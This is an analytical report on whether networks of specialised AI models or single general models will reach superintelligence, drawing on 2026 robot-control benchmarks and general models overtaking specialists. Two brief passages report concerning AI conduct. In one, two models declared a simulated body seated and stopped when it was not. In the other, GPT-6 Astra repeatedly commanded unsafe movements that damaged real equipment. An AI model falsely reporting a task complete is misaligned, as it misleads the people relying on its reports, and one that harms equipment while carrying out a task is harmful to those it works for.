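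The idea of dispersed knowledge, usually associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that much of the knowledge that matters in an economy is local and no central planner can collect it all. The operators of a cement works, for example, know how their kiln behaves in damp weather. A model trained on the kiln's records could learn this too, but a general model couldn't if the company never shared them.

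How far the economic case goes depends on costs. If a specialist and a general model do a task equally well, the specialist saves money only if

$$c_s + k < c_g$$

where $c_s$ and $c_g$ are the costs of running the specialist and the general model on the task, and $k$ is the cost per task of finding, checking and connecting the specialist. Tomašev and colleagues expect the network to stay sparse if costs like $k$ remain high. If shared standards bring them close to zero, the network could grow very quickly, perhaps faster than anyone can make it safe.

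Falling running costs make the condition harder to meet. Genewein and colleagues estimate that, on current trends, the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. Suppose a general model costs $1 per task and a specialist costs 10 cents, which saves 90 cents. At that rate, both are 64 times cheaper after three years, and the saving shrinks to about 1.4 cents. Unless $k$ has fallen just as fast, the specialist may no longer be worth using. The kiln model is much less vulnerable to this than a specialist whose only advantage is its price.

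The resources that specialisation frees make a network more capable only if someone uses them for work that was previously out of reach. Genewein and colleagues describe a possible loop in which specialisation frees resources, the group uses them to grow, and the larger group has room for more specialities. They regard this loop as one of the main ways human groups became more capable, but leave open whether it will matter much for AI.

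*Orchestrating Intelligence* contains a more direct argument from cost to capability. The computation $C$ needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters $N$ (the adjustable numbers that store what it learns) multiplied by the amount of training data $D$. Developers get the best results by increasing the two together, so

$$C \propto N D, \qquad D \propto N, \qquad \text{hence}\quad C \propto N^2.$$

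The computation needed to train one model with 500 billion parameters could instead train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion each. The 10,000 small models would have 50 trillion parameters in total, 100 times as many as the large one, so they could store far more knowledge. Drexler thinks this suits the structure of knowledge, which he pictures as a compact core of general principles surrounded by increasingly specialised fields. Large models would handle the core and coordinate the smaller models.

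But together the small models also need 100 times as much data as the large model, because there are 10,000 of them and each trains on a hundredth as much. They could share the same general data, but then much of the extra capacity would be used to store the same knowledge thousands of times. Some fields may not have enough text, and in physical sectors someone has to produce much of the data with machines.

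Drexler recognises that creating a good specialist model takes not only computation but also people who know the field, to choose the data and judge the results. These people mostly work in hospitals, universities and engineering departments, not at AI companies. He expects AI assistants to guide them through the work. Materials scientists, for instance, might build their own models and eventually combine them with simulations of atoms.

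### Narrow tools, limited agents or full AGIs

Writers who expect a network disagree most about how capable its members would be. At one extreme, *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) suggests that AGI could be an "archipelago of experts", made up of millions of narrow modules with only tenuous connections between them. Kilov disputes the view, held by some researchers, that real intelligence means applying a few general ideas to many problems. He argues that human experts seldom work this way. For example, surgeons who are skilled at one procedure don't automatically do well at similar ones, and neurologists are poor at diagnosing heart cases.

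Kilov also cites an experiment on analogies. Participants read about a general who captures a fortress by splitting his army into small groups that arrive along different roads. They were then asked how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The answer is to aim weak rays from several directions, but in one version only 3 of 15 people found it. Kilov argues that if such brittle human thinking counts as intelligence, a large enough collection of brittle modules should too.

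This is an argument about what counts as AGI, and someone could accept it without expecting anyone to build an archipelago. It also fits badly with the premise that joined systems can do what no member can, because isolated modules would struggle with problems that need two fields together. The tumour experiment suggests that they would lack the ability to notice when knowledge from one field applies to another. In another version, the experimenters told people to use the story, and all of them solved the problem. In a network, the orchestrator would have to notice which module's knowledge was relevant, and that takes some general ability.

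In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova and colleagues at Princeton University propose societies of small language models, each trained on an explicit map of one field's concepts, with a small orchestrator to coordinate them. They believe large models reason deeply only in areas like mathematics and programming, where such structure already exists. As more models were added, the society would approach the breadth of AGI and make a single large model redundant.

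In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, by contrast, large models do the orchestrating, and being a generalist becomes one speciality among many. Drexler thinks an orchestrator needs to ask the right questions more than it needs encyclopedic knowledge. That seems right up to a point, but a small model might not know enough to realise, for example, that a question about a drug's safety also involves how it is manufactured. If orchestrating needs a very capable general model, the network will contain the system most likely to make its specialists unnecessary.

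Tomašev and colleagues envisage a group of agents that each fall short of AGI. The agents can differ in their tools, or in the software around each model, which can steer it towards one kind of work. A better orchestrator could suddenly make the group general, even if its members did not improve. Tomašev and colleagues also think agents might manage without a central orchestrator, by borrowing or buying skills from one another.

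Genewein and colleagues describe a network whose members are already AGIs and reach superintelligence by working together. This is one of their four routes from AGI to superintelligence, along with scaling up, new kinds of algorithm and recursive improvement, and they expect progress on several at once. AGIs could organise themselves in ways that people can't. For example, an AGI chief executive might talk to every employee directly, so a large company would need fewer layers of management.

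This route doesn't depend on specialists, though, since the members could all be copies of one model. Genewein and colleagues observe that specialisation in today's groups of agents is often superficial, because the members are the same general model with different instructions. Such groups gain mostly from working in parallel.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, include people in the network. In their view, intelligence has always been social. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the group, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and bureaucracy produced institutions that could do more than the people in them understood. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could run a system of grain accounts without understanding its role in the wider economy. They expect the next leap in intelligence to come from billions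 of people interacting with even more AI agents. They describe this growth using the model of a city, which Hanson uses to argue that no one system will race ahead.

Evans and colleagues draw part of their evidence from within single models. They report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 work through hard problems by simulating a debate between different points of view. This behaviour becomes more common when developers reward a model only for accurate reasoning. The team also primed and amplified the behaviour, and concluded that it explains the models' advantage on hard problems.

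This is good evidence that debate helps, but it supports the single-model view at least as well as the network argument, since one model can produce every side of a debate. Separate systems have a clear advantage only if they know or can do different things, as a weather model and a robot controller do. The sides of a debate within one model's reasoning all draw on the same training.

### The missing physical sectors

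Most of this literature is about language models and software. Kilov imagines modules that diagnose eye diseases, optimise supply chains and read legal documents. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* describes physical laws as a source of structure for training models, which then answer questions. Evans and colleagues write mainly about institutions, and Tomašev and colleagues mention that agents might hire people to do physical tasks.

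Drexler comes closest to the physical version of this argument. His 2019 report discusses self-driving cars and engineering design, and notes that developers can pool the experience of a whole fleet, which may amount to millions of miles a day. *Orchestrating Intelligence* describes Biomni, a Stanford University system in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Biomni is a good example of a general model drawing on specialists, though it works through software and data.

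Physical work makes some of the premises easier to defend and others harder. Specialists have a better chance of keeping their advantage where the knowledge comes from particular machines and nobody has written it down. But physical systems are slower to multiply, because a company can copy a software agent in seconds, while a thousand more robot arms require factories, floor space and maintenance. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that AI research can't speed up without limit if it has to wait for physical experiments or the manufacture of better chips.

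## Robots as the test case for joining reasoning and physical skill

Robots provide the most direct evidence so far on whether a general model and a physical specialist perform better together than alone. In 2026, several teams connected general models to robots in different ways and measured how often each setup completed a task. Most of this work involved one or two robot arms moving household objects, in simulation or on a table.

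### Three ways to connect a general model to a robot

A general model can enter the formula for a vision-language-action model (VLA), $\pi(A_t \mid I_t, \ell_t, q_t)$, in three places.

The general model can direct the specialist, the VLA, by supplying the instruction $\ell_t$. Suppose someone asks a robot to make a table safe for a child. The general model works out which objects are dangerous and sends the VLA a simple instruction, such as "put the scissors in the box". The VLA makes the movements, and the general model checks a new picture before it sends the next instruction.

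The general model can correct the specialist by changing the output $A_t$. The VLA proposes its next movements, and the general model accepts them, edits them or substitutes its own. This allows small adjustments that are awkward to put into an instruction, such as shifting the gripper two centimetres before it closes. But the general model has to review many more decisions.

The general model can also produce the movements itself, without $\pi$. It usually outputs a target position and angle for the gripper, and ordinary geometry software calculates the joint angles needed to reach them. That software involves no learning, so it is an instrument, like a furnace. Alternatively, the general model can write a control program and let it run.

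When one system directs or corrects another, the two form a small network, but a general model that produces a robot's movements itself is a single system with instruments. If such a model controlled robots as well as the joined systems do, robot control would give very little support to the argument that specialised and general systems could together form a superintelligence.

### Direct control in July 2026

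*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, tested twelve general models on a range of robot bodies, most of them simulated. The arm-control test used LIBERO, a set of 40 kitchen-like tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. After each movement, the model received a camera image and force readings and output the gripper's next movement. Each model attempted every task five times. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%, with the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completing 11 of its 200 attempts.

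Much of the difficulty was in locating objects. Berman and colleagues gave the models a cursor they could move over the gripper camera's image to find out which object was at a given point and how far away it was. On ten of the tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Depth maps and outlines of the objects, which contain similar information in a more diffuse form, made little difference.

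The team then let the models supervise a VLA called MolmoAct. Every model did far better this way than when it controlled the robot directly, but none did as well as MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview did worse than two older Claude models because it overrode MolmoAct's good proposals more often.

Berman and colleagues got a different result on three tasks they invented, which MolmoAct could not do at all on its own. Mythos Preview, supervising MolmoAct, completed a substantial share of them. With only 12 attempts per task, the size of the gain is uncertain, but the network argument depends on results like this. The weaker general models followed MolmoAct's proposals about as often on these tasks as on familiar ones, which suggests that they couldn't recognise when a task was beyond its ability.

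Legged robots showed a similar dependence on specialised systems. No model could make a collapsed humanoid stand up. With a pretrained walking controller that accepted simple commands for speed and direction, models could steer a four-legged robot to a marked table. But none could take it once around an office corridor, because they lost track of where it was. One model saw the table reflected in a glass door and drove the robot towards the door until someone stopped it.

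### The speed gap

A legged robot can fall over while a general model is still computing. Berman and colleagues estimate that real-time balance needs about 83 decisions a second, while the models, with extended reasoning switched off, made between 0.2 and 0.4. The shortfall is therefore

$$\frac{83}{0.4} \approx 208 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{83}{0.2} = 415$$

times. Response times would have to halve about eight or nine times to close it. The balance tests paused the simulation while the model computed, so even the poor results show what models could do with unlimited time.

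More accurate models can be slower. In *MotorMind*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) asked several models to choose the type of the next action from pictures of a manipulation task. GPT-6 Astra chose correctly 60% of the time and averaged 8.7 seconds per query across the team's questions. A small model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, took 0.28 seconds but chose correctly 36% of the time.

A fast specialist avoids the problem by handling the movements between the general model's decisions. The general model can also avoid it by writing a control program. In Anthropic's tests, several models wrote Python programs that kept a simulated four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, about as long as the test lasted. They could also spend up to four hours training a small neural network to control the robot. A general model that does this has built its own specialist. So even if high-speed work always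 needs a separate controller, human developers of specialists may have no lasting advantage.

Robot arms fixed to a table can usually wait for the next command without falling over, which makes them an unusually easy case for slow general models. Most of the strong results of 2026 come from these arms.

### Directing skills that do not change

In *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency*, also from July, Galanti, Shah and Dao (2026) tested how much a robot gains from better direction alone. Their system, Pigey, connects a general model to two existing skills, which they did not train further. One is a VLA called π0.5, and the other is a planner that calculates how to grasp an object and move it without collisions.

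One of the tasks was "Pick up the doll and put it in the basket", with the doll hidden under a box. Pigey handles it roughly as follows:

1. The general model calls a tool that returns a picture, the robot's state and a list of detected objects. The list contains no doll.
2. The model infers that the doll may be under the box, so the box has to move first.
3. It asks the planner to pick up the box. The arm moves, and a sensor in the gripper reports whether the fingers are holding anything.
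4. The model has the arm put the box aside and asks for a new list of objects, which now includes the doll.
5. It asks the planner to pick up the doll. If the gripper comes up empty, it tries once more and then passes the job to the VLA.
6. Once the sensor and the picture confirm the grasp, the arm drops the doll into the basket. The model takes a last look before it declares the task complete.

Pigey succeeded in all five attempts. The VLA and the planner, each given the whole instruction directly, failed in all five. The general model had some help with the inference from its standing instructions, which included moving a likely cover aside when it couldn't see the target.

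Across 30 tasks on a real robot arm, with five attempts at each, the VLA succeeded 16.7% of the time, the planner 48.7% and Pigey 97.3%. Based on the results for each task, a router that sent each one to whichever skill did better at it would have succeeded in 78 of the 150 attempts, or 52%, compared with Pigey's 146. Choosing the right skill therefore explains only a small part of Pigey's lead over the planner. The rest comes from splitting tasks into steps, checking the results and trying again.

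Direction helped most when understanding the instruction was harder than making the movement. On its own, the VLA succeeded 95% of the time on simple requests to move a named object, but it failed every time someone asked it for an ingredient of ratatouille or for the smallest object on the table. In 86 of its 125 failures, the first error it couldn't recover from was going for the wrong object. The 30 tasks were chosen to expose failures of this kind, so the average is weak evidence of how often they would occur in a home or factory.

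Galanti and colleagues ran their simulation tests on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects, positions and goals of the LIBERO tasks. The VLA alone averaged 12.8%. Pigey reached 53.3% with the best of nine general models and 44.3% with the weakest, so the gain did not depend on one exceptional model.

Better use of the same VLA can't be credited with all of this gain, because in simulation Pigey also had hand-written tools for grasping and placing objects, which the VLA alone did not. Li and colleagues later reached 53.8% on altered LIBERO-PRO tasks with a general model and no VLA. Their system outputs commands such as "move forward by 12.20mm" and checks the result. The two teams used different selections of tasks, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they leave open how much the VLA contributed to Pigey's simulated results.

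With the general model directing, a task on the real robot took two to six minutes, required 3 to 15 calls to the model, and cost 2 to 50 cents.

### GPT-6 Astra against forty robot policies

The case for replacing robot specialists became much stronger in September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The main evidence comes from *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests robot policies on varied and difficult work. It has 42 simulated tasks for a pair of arms and 18 tasks on real robots. The simulated tasks fall into five groups, which test adaptation to new scenes, memory, precision, long sequences and open-ended instructions.

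*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra 50 times on each simulated task. At every turn the model received three camera images and the position of both grippers, then output new target positions. It succeeded in 472 of 2,100 attempts, or 22.5%, a higher rate than any of the 40 robot policies on the public leaderboard as of 10 September. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.9% with the same software.

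The average hides large differences. The table gives success rates in per cent for Astra and the two policies that came next.

| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GalaxeaVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scenes | 30.5 | 11.0 | 12.8 |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Memory | 38.7 | 47.4 | 7.3 |
| Long sequences | 8.3 | 19.5 | 32.3 |
| Precision | 4.0 | 16.8 | 20.4 |
| Average | 22.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |

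Giving each kind of task to whichever of the three did best at it would have produced an average of about 32%. This figure is optimistic because it relies on knowing the scores in advance. Still, it shows that the specialists had abilities Astra lacked, even though Astra came first.

Results on individual tasks show the contrast more clearly. Astra pushed a T-shaped block into place in 60% of attempts, while no specialist succeeded in more than 1%. In a mahjong task, Zhang and colleagues recorded Astra choosing the correct tile, but it completed the task in none of its 50 attempts, while GalaxeaVLA succeeded in 90% of its attempts. Astra also knocked over a tower while reaching for the next block.

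Showing Astra one example of a task did not help. On a matched set of attempts, success fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when the example consisted of images and gripper positions, and to 12.9% when it was text. This may be because Astra usually understood the task already and failed on the movements.

The comparison with the specialists was not entirely even, because Astra received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the 40 policies had not had. Astra also did badly on real hardware. Zhang and colleagues stopped those tests after the model repeatedly commanded unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. Although Astra overtook the specialists on the benchmark, every system still failed most of the time, and a score of 22.5% would be too low for almost any job.

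### Better at planning than at handling objects

Other general models may share Astra's weakness. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten of them on the Embodied Agent Arena, a set of 1,000 cases. In its 157 planning procedures, which cover household tasks, navigation and science, the model combines ready-made operations such as picking up or heating an object. Its 182 manipulation tasks require the model to control a robot arm or gripper.

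Astra completed 80.3% of the planning tasks, the highest score, but only 41.8% of the manipulation tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best manipulation score, 47.8%, and completed 48.4% of the planning tasks. The two parts contain different tasks, so the gap between a model's two scores doesn't measure a lack of physical skill. But the results show that a model can lead at planning without leading at manipulation.

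The manipulation ranking is fragile too. Opus 5.5 finished only seven tasks ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, with one attempt per task. If the 13 collections that supplied the tasks are weighted equally, Argon leads 47.4% to 44.5%.

The models often failed after a sensible start. No model got the simulated body to sit down in any of the eight tasks that required it. On one of them, two models issued the command to sit, reported that they were seated and stopped, although the simulator did not record the body as seated. In another test, the models had to reach five goals in a row by writing programs for a robot arm, and a program could run without errors but still fail to put the object where it needed to be. Of the 65 attempts that hit a program error, 62 later ran without one, but only three of these reached all five goals.

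Adding more general models had limited benefit. Astra alone completed 126 of the 157 planning tasks. Astra and Argon completed 137 between them, and adding the other eight models raised the total to only 142. Huang and colleagues calculated these combined totals afterwards and did not run the models as a team. In a network made up only of general models, the models would probably share many weaknesses.

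Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what goes wrong in *AgentRoboCritic*. They had Astra state its aim before each movement, then used Astra again to judge from the pictures whether the movement had achieved it. Across 12 benchmarks, only 0.2% of failed movements departed from the stated object, category or order. Grasping was the most common problem on most benchmarks. About three in five grasping failures happened as the fingers closed, typically because the gripper was slightly too high or too far to one side.

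This measure counts a movement as a wrong choice only if it departs from the stated aim, so a movement that faithfully carried out a bad plan would not count. The judge also agreed with human labels on whether a movement had succeeded only about 79% of the time. Even so, the pattern fits the tests by Anthropic and Zhang's team, in which models often identified the right object and then missed it.

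Astra often recovered from its mistakes. Half of its successful attempts included at least one failed movement, and it eventually corrected 58% of all failures, but only about a third of its failures to align one part with another. Repeated attempts help a robot pick up a dropped block, but they help less with fitting a plug into a socket.

### Correcting a specialist's movements

If general models can work out what to do and specialists are better at the movement itself, having the general model correct the specialist ought to combine their strengths. The Galbot Team tested this in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) by letting Astra review actions proposed by π0.5, a vision-language-action model. Astra could run the first part of a proposal or replace it with a short correction of its own.

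| Test, all simulated | VLA alone | Astra alone | Astra correcting the VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, ten tasks | 16% (published result) | 26% | 48% |
| RoboLab, ten tasks | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| Kitchen work with a mobile robot, 15 tasks | 23% | 33% | 39% |
| Work with robot hands, ten tasks (points out of 100) | 44 | 17 | 62 |

On RoboDojo, the joined system did much better than either part. The VLA supplied 86% of the movements, so fairly few corrections were enough to change the result. Fairly few were also enough with the robot hands, where Astra supplied only 12% of the movements.

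RoboLab, which consists mostly of picking up and placing objects with one arm, gave the opposite result. Astra did slightly better alone than with the VLA, probably because the RoboLab version of π0.5 had not been trained on the tasks in the test, while the RoboDojo and robot-hand versions had.

The kitchen tests support this explanation. On single tasks from the VLA's training, the VLA succeeded in 13 of 25 attempts, both alone and with Astra's corrections, while Astra alone succeeded in 7. On new combinations of tasks, Astra alone succeeded in 14 of 25 attempts, compared with 9 when it corrected the VLA and 1 for the VLA alone. So the VLA helped with tasks it was trained on but seems to have hindered Astra on new combinations. The joined system's overall lead, 29 successes to 25 in 75 attempts, could easily be due to chance.

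The most recent comparison is *Embo-Harness*, from November (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers varied the software around Astra one part at a time and kept whatever worked best. Their system succeeded 83.3% of the time on the full RoboLab-120 benchmark of 120 tabletop tasks, compared with 57.1% for the best earlier system and 42.9% for the best specialised policy.

The earlier system also used Astra, so a better general model does not explain the improvement. Sharper camera images seem to have mattered a great deal. In trials on 20 of the tasks, raising the resolution from 224 × 126 to 640 × 360 pixels increased success from 65.0% to 83.3%. The final design can also refine proposals from a VLA, so this specialist model may have contributed to the score on the full benchmark.

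Wu and colleagues compared ways of using a VLA on the same 20 tasks, with three runs of each. Astra alone succeeded in 54 of 60 runs (90.0%). When it could choose at each step between acting itself and handing over to the VLA, it succeeded in 35 (58.3%). When it refined the VLA's proposals, it succeeded in 58 (96.7%).

The difference between 54 and 58 could well be chance. The two methods produced eight failures in 120 runs, six for one and two for the other. If they were equally good, and every run were independent, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be

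$$p = 2\sum_{k=6}^{8} \frac{\binom{60}{k}\binom{60}{8-k}}{\binom{120}{8}} \approx 0.27$$

A difference this large would turn up in about one in four such experiments even if refinement had no effect. The evidence is even weaker than that suggests, because three runs of one task are not independent tests. If the true success rates were 90.0% and 96.7%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require roughly 220 independent runs of each method. Refinement also took longer, at 14.8 minutes compared with 10.5.

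The drop from 54 to 35 is far too large to attribute to chance. Astra handed most of the work to the VLA, even when it was unreliable. In July, Mythos Preview had made the opposite mistake and overridden a VLA that was doing well. In both cases the general model misjudged the VLA's reliability, and the combined system did worse than one of its parts alone. Wu and colleagues suggest giving the general model examples of the VLA's successes and failures, or an estimate of its confidence.

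### Which jobs still need a robot specialist

A general model can now often replace a VLA for picking up ordinary objects and putting them somewhere else, if a pause of several seconds doesn't matter. In the search for a turbine coating, a general model could therefore put a coated disc in a furnace, which would leave the materials model as the main specialised model.

Specialists fare much better where the hard part is continuous contact. The Galbot Team compared Astra with small controllers trained to turn an object within a robot hand. Continuous turning requires some fingers to let go and move while others hold on. With a cylinder, the trained controller stayed close to the moving target 77% of the time, and Astra did so 0.5% of the time. With a block, both kept hold throughout, but Astra turned it too slowly.

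A general model is most useful for directing a specialist when the specialist can make each movement but cannot interpret the request. Pigey's results on the real robot are the best evidence for this. Correcting a specialist works best when it has practised similar movements and makes occasional mistakes that the general model can see. If the specialist has never encountered the task, its proposals may only hinder the general model.

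These conclusions may not last long. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differed about 25-fold on RoboDojo with the same controls. Training data for the specialists is growing as well, so the boundary between general models and specialists could move in either direction. Results from one autumn cannot show how long specialists will keep their advantage in precision.

### What tabletop tests leave out

Simulation makes repeated trials easy, but it often removes the problems that matter most on a real robot, such as delay. The Galbot Team had Astra plan the whole-body movements of a simulated humanoid on an obstacle course, and none of five attempts reached the goal. The last attempt covered 30 seconds of movement and used 250 calls to the model, averaging 40 seconds each. A real humanoid would have fallen over during the first call, but the simulation paused for each one, for a total of about two and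 three-quarter hours.

Simulators also simplify friction, flexible materials and wear, and simulated collisions cause no damage. Tests on real robots are still small by comparison. Wu and colleagues ran 20 trials on a real robot arm, and 15 succeeded. All ten attempts at stacking blocks and packing fruit worked, but only five of the ten at washing dishes and arranging flowers did. The failures came mainly from difficulty locating a small tap switch and lining stems up with the mouth of a vase.

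Reliability over a working day is another gap. A robot that succeeds at 96.7% of its tasks has about a 51% chance of completing 20 in a row, if failures are independent. Someone has to notice and fix each failure. Most of these tests reset the scene after every attempt, so one mistake doesn't affect the next attempt.

The range of tasks is also narrow. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) notes that each of the autumn reports on Astra focuses on particular benchmarks or settings. None of the experiments described here covers welding, surgery, harvesting or repairing a machine whose parts have rusted together. Those jobs depend on force, tools and local knowledge much more than stacking blocks does.

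An adult could do most of these tasks in a few seconds and almost without fail. Pigey found a doll under a box, which it could not have done with either of its two skills alone. This supports the premise that joined systems can have abilities their parts lack. But evidence that a network can outperform people at physical work would have to come from tasks that skilled people find hard.

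## Whether general models will replace specialised ones

By late 2026, general models could often replace specialised ones for robots picking things up and putting them down, but not for work that requires precise contact. The network argument depends on specialists keeping some advantage across physical sectors generally, including fields like weather forecasting that don't involve handling objects. On the single-model view, one general model, or copies of it, will reach superintelligence first and make most specialists unnecessary.

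### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for general approaches comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton. Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective".

Richard Sutton's explanation starts from the falling price of computing. A researcher who wants results soon has a roughly fixed amount of computing power, so the obvious way to improve a system is to build in what people already know about the problem. A few years later much more computing power is available, and a method that can use it to search or learn overtakes the system with built-in knowledge. In chess, deep search beat programs designed around how strong players think.

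Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" gives good reason to expect learned systems to replace hand-built ones, but much less reason to expect one model to replace many. Sutton was writing about methods, and developers can use a general method to train a very narrow system. The weather model AIFS and Figure's balance model both fit the lesson, since they are learned systems that do the work of hand-built ones, but each is still a specialist.

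Sutton's argument is a bigger problem for the society of small models that Belova and colleagues propose in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, because each model depends on an explicit map of its field's concepts. If Sutton is right, these maps will help for a few years and then no longer be worth the effort.

### Transfer between subjects

Getting from the bitter lesson to the single-model view takes another premise: that a model trained on many subjects learns each one better than a model trained on that subject alone. Researchers call this transfer. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured it for language models that learned English text first and Python code afterwards. Their results roughly followed

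$$D_T = k\, D_F^{\,0.18}\, N^{\,0.38}$$

where $D_F$ is the amount of Python in the training data, $N$ is the model's number of parameters and $k$ is a constant. $D_T$ is the extra Python that a model with no English training would have needed to do equally well.

A model ten times larger gets about 2.4 times as much benefit from the same English text ($10^{0.38}$). This favours large general models and suggests that their advantage grows with size. But a hundred times more Python raises that benefit ($D_T$) only about 2.3 times, so it falls roughly 44-fold relative to the amount of Python.

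The formula is only a loose guide to physical fields, because Hernandez and colleagues fitted it to cases where Python data was scarce, and English and Python are both text. If the pattern holds in physical fields, general training should help most where measurements are few, as with a new class of alloys, and least where data are plentiful, as with weather.

### General models that overtook tuned ones

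General models quickly overtook several specialised language models. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters, on its own archive of financial documents together with general text. Later that year Li, Chan and colleagues, in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, found that GPT-4 did better than BloombergGPT on most of the tests they compared.

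Google's Med-PaLM 2, a model tuned for medicine, scored 86.5% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, got 90.2% from GPT-4 without further training. They added similar solved questions to the prompt, had the model reason step by step, and took the most common answer from several attempts with the answer options shuffled.

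A general model also outperformed a specialised one in competitive programming. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI tuned a model for programming and gave it a hand-designed procedure for choosing among thousands of candidate programs. This system scored 213 points. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the later model o3 scored about 396 on the same problems without the hand-designed procedure, enough for a gold medal.

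General models have done well in mathematics, a field that had seemed suited to specialised tools such as AlphaGeometry, which combined a formal language for geometry with a program that made deductions in it. In 2025, The Decoder reported that an experimental OpenAI model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in ordinary language, without code or mathematical software. In a statement quoted by Willison, OpenAI's Alexander Wei credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and the use of more computing power when answering. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, a general model that OpenAI had not trained specifically for mathematics also settled a famous question about distances between points.

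These cases are a strong warning to anyone building a specialist out of a language model, but weaker evidence about AIFS or AlphaFold 3. The specialised systems that lost in finance, medicine and programming took in and produced text, as did the general models that beat them, and differed mainly in training data and surrounding software. A better base model could therefore erase their advantage without handling any new kind of data.

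### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that one unreleased model had produced on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI lists 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. For 42%, the release included a complete proof that the software Lean can check. One paper proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis made with AI followed in November.

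OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after their release because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues count another 14 that needed repairs, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level.

Most of OpenAI's new mathematical results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). A month earlier, OpenAI had used 10,000 agents and millions of dollars of computing on the Navier–Stokes problem, a contrast that Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes from *Scientific American*. The problems differ, and OpenAI says the zeta function result did not come from its standard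 procedure. Even so, there are now a few hundred counterexamples to the idea that hard research needs a large group of agents.

The price was low but not as low as it first looks. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result used $100 to $1,000 of computing. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, however, and got results on 372. If the failed attempts cost about as much as the successful ones, each problem with a result cost

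$$\frac{4{,}000}{372} \times (\$100 \text{ to } \$1{,}000) \approx \$1{,}100 \text{ to } \$11{,}000,$$

which is still very little for a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that anyone can draw conclusions about other fields from this. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complains that OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about the model's design or training. He says it may be a step towards AGI, but could also be "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data in a verifiable domain". Software can check formal proofs, so developers can reward a model for correct ones millions of times. They have no comparable check for a ceramic coating that takes 500 hours to test.

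OpenAI's scores for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, are some evidence on this point. The last column gives the share of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's score and 100% that GPT-6 Astra closed.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | 83.0% | 97.6% | 86% |
| Scientific work through a command line | 22.4% | 64.6% | 54% |
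| Professional tasks (AutomationBench) | 18.1% | 41.4% | 28% |
| Genetics (GeneBench Pro) | 32.3% | 37.1% | 7% |
| Medicinal chemistry (MedChemBench) | 47.4% | 49.3% | 4% |
| Life sciences (LifeSciBench) | 59.9% | 60.3% | 1% |

A generation of progress brought scores on a mathematics benchmark close to the maximum but barely changed those in biology and medicinal chemistry. The tests aren't equally hard, and flawed questions may make top scores impossible on some of them. But if better reasoning carried over easily to every subject, the scores in the last three rows should have risen more.

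The same page has an example that suggests the opposite. On a test of converting printed string quartets into digital notation, Sol scored 0.19 out of 1 and Astra scored 0.84. Reading sheet music is a narrow skill with its own research literature, yet a general model went from very poor to good at it in one release. A company that sells a specialised model can't assume it will have much warning before a general model catches up.

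### Weather, proteins and materials

Specialised models in the physical sciences often work with data that is not text. The weather model AIFS, for example, takes in and produces maps with hundreds of thousands of points. When ECMWF tested a general model on a forecasting job, the model had to fetch and plot a forecast that a weather system had already made.

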